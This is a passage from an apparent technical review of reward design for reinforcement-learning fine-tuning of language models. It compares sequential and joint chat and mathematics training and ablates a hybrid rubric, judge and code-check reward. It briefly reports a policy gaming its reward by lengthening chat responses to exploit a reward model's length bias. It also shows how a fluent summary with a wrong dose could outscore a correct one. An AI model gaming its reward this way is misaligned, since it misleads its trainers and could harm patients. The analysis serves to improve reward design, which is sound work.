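| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1% |

Training on the general reward alone lowered accuracy in mathematics by 12 points. Training on it after mathematics training erased the gain and left accuracy well below its starting point. Training on both rewards at once kept almost all of the gain and still improved open-ended responses. Bhandari and colleagues saw similar forgetting but did not test joint training.

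The sequence that ended with mathematics may be the best compromise. It scored highest on Arena-Hard, even though its last stage contained no chat. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect this is because Arena-Hard includes mathematics and code problems.

Amazon used the reverse order, putting the general reward last, and lost almost nothing. Training length could explain the difference, since Amazon's researchers stopped after 29 iterations, while the combined runs here could last 15,000 steps. DeepSeek also used the preference reward late, but added it to a mixture that included reasoning problems. A developer who ends with a general reward model should therefore either keep that stage short or include some task prompts in it.

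The comparison is less controlled than it looks in the table, because the chat-only policy trained on just 1,000 prompts, while the joint run used 50,000 chat prompts and 100,000 mathematics problems. The joint run's higher score on Arena-Hard could come from the extra data. The difference in data is less likely to explain the large losses in mathematics, since they appear in both runs that ended with chat.

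Each prompt in this study had only one reward, so the experiment provides evidence about forgetting but little evidence about whether a second score would stop a policy from exploiting the first. The policy's chat responses did grow longer as it exploited Athene's bias toward longer responses, so the researchers corrected for length when they chose which checkpoint to keep.

### A hybrid reward tested part by part

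Weng and colleagues score each response in up to three ways. A rubric, written in advance for each prompt, gives a score s_r for specific requirements. A language model gives an overall score s_g without seeing the rubric. Where the prompt contains rules that code can check, such as a length limit, the share of checks passed gives a third score, s_c. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is

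(s_r + s_c + α · s_g)/(2 + α),

or (s_r + α · s_g)/(1 + α) when there is nothing for code to check. The weight α falls during training, because the researchers expected overall impressions to be most useful early on. They did not test other schedules.

They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards, keeping the prompts, settings and training budget fixed, which makes this the best-controlled test of a combined reward among these systems. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

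| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 ± 0.4 | 50.4 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 ± 0.5 | 58.7 ± 0.3 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 ± 0.9 | 53.2 ± 0.6 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 ± 0.3 | 58.4 ± 0.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 ± 0.3 | 59.3 ± 0.5 |

The average across all three benchmarks was 47.2 with the rubric alone, 47.8 with the overall score added, and 49.9 with the code checks added as well. Adding a general judgement to a specific one gained only 0.6 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the same language model produced both scores, so they may have shared many errors. The code checks, which do not depend on that model's judgement, added 2.1 points. They have an advantage on IFEval, however, because it tests the same kind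 of rule that they reward.

On RewardBench 2, the overall score alone reached 80.0, the rubric alone 77.0 and the two together 84.7. Combining them gained almost five points in ranking fixed responses but less than one in policy training. Similarly, the Skywork model scored 84.1 on the benchmark, only a point below the full hybrid's 85.1, but the policy trained on it averaged 44.2, nearly six points below the policy trained on the full hybrid.

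The Skywork model's largest gain was in writing, and its results on precise instructions were mixed. It slightly lowered the IFEval score, as an earlier version had in the checklist experiments, but raised the score on IFBench, the third benchmark, from 13.4 to 17.9. Chang and colleagues also found that a Skywork model could not judge complex instructions reliably. A general reward model of this kind may therefore be better suited to judging overall quality than to checking requirements. The hospital has that role in mind for it, but Weng and colleagues did not test the Skywork model combined with a rubric, which is the test that would matter most to the hospital.

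A hospital would also need to change their formula. Suppose it wrote a program to compare the doses in a summary with the patient's record, since Weng and colleagues' programs check only surface features such as length. A fluent summary with a wrong dose might score 0.9 on the rubric, 0.9 overall and 0 on the dose check, while a clumsy but correct one scores 0.4, 0.3 and 1. With α = 1, the dangerous summary gets the higher combined score, 0.60 to 0.57. If α fell to zero, the correct one would score higher, 0.70 to 0.45, but by then the policy might have spent many steps learning to write fluent summaries with wrong doses. The hospital could avoid this problem from the first step by ranking any summary that fails the dose check below all those that pass.
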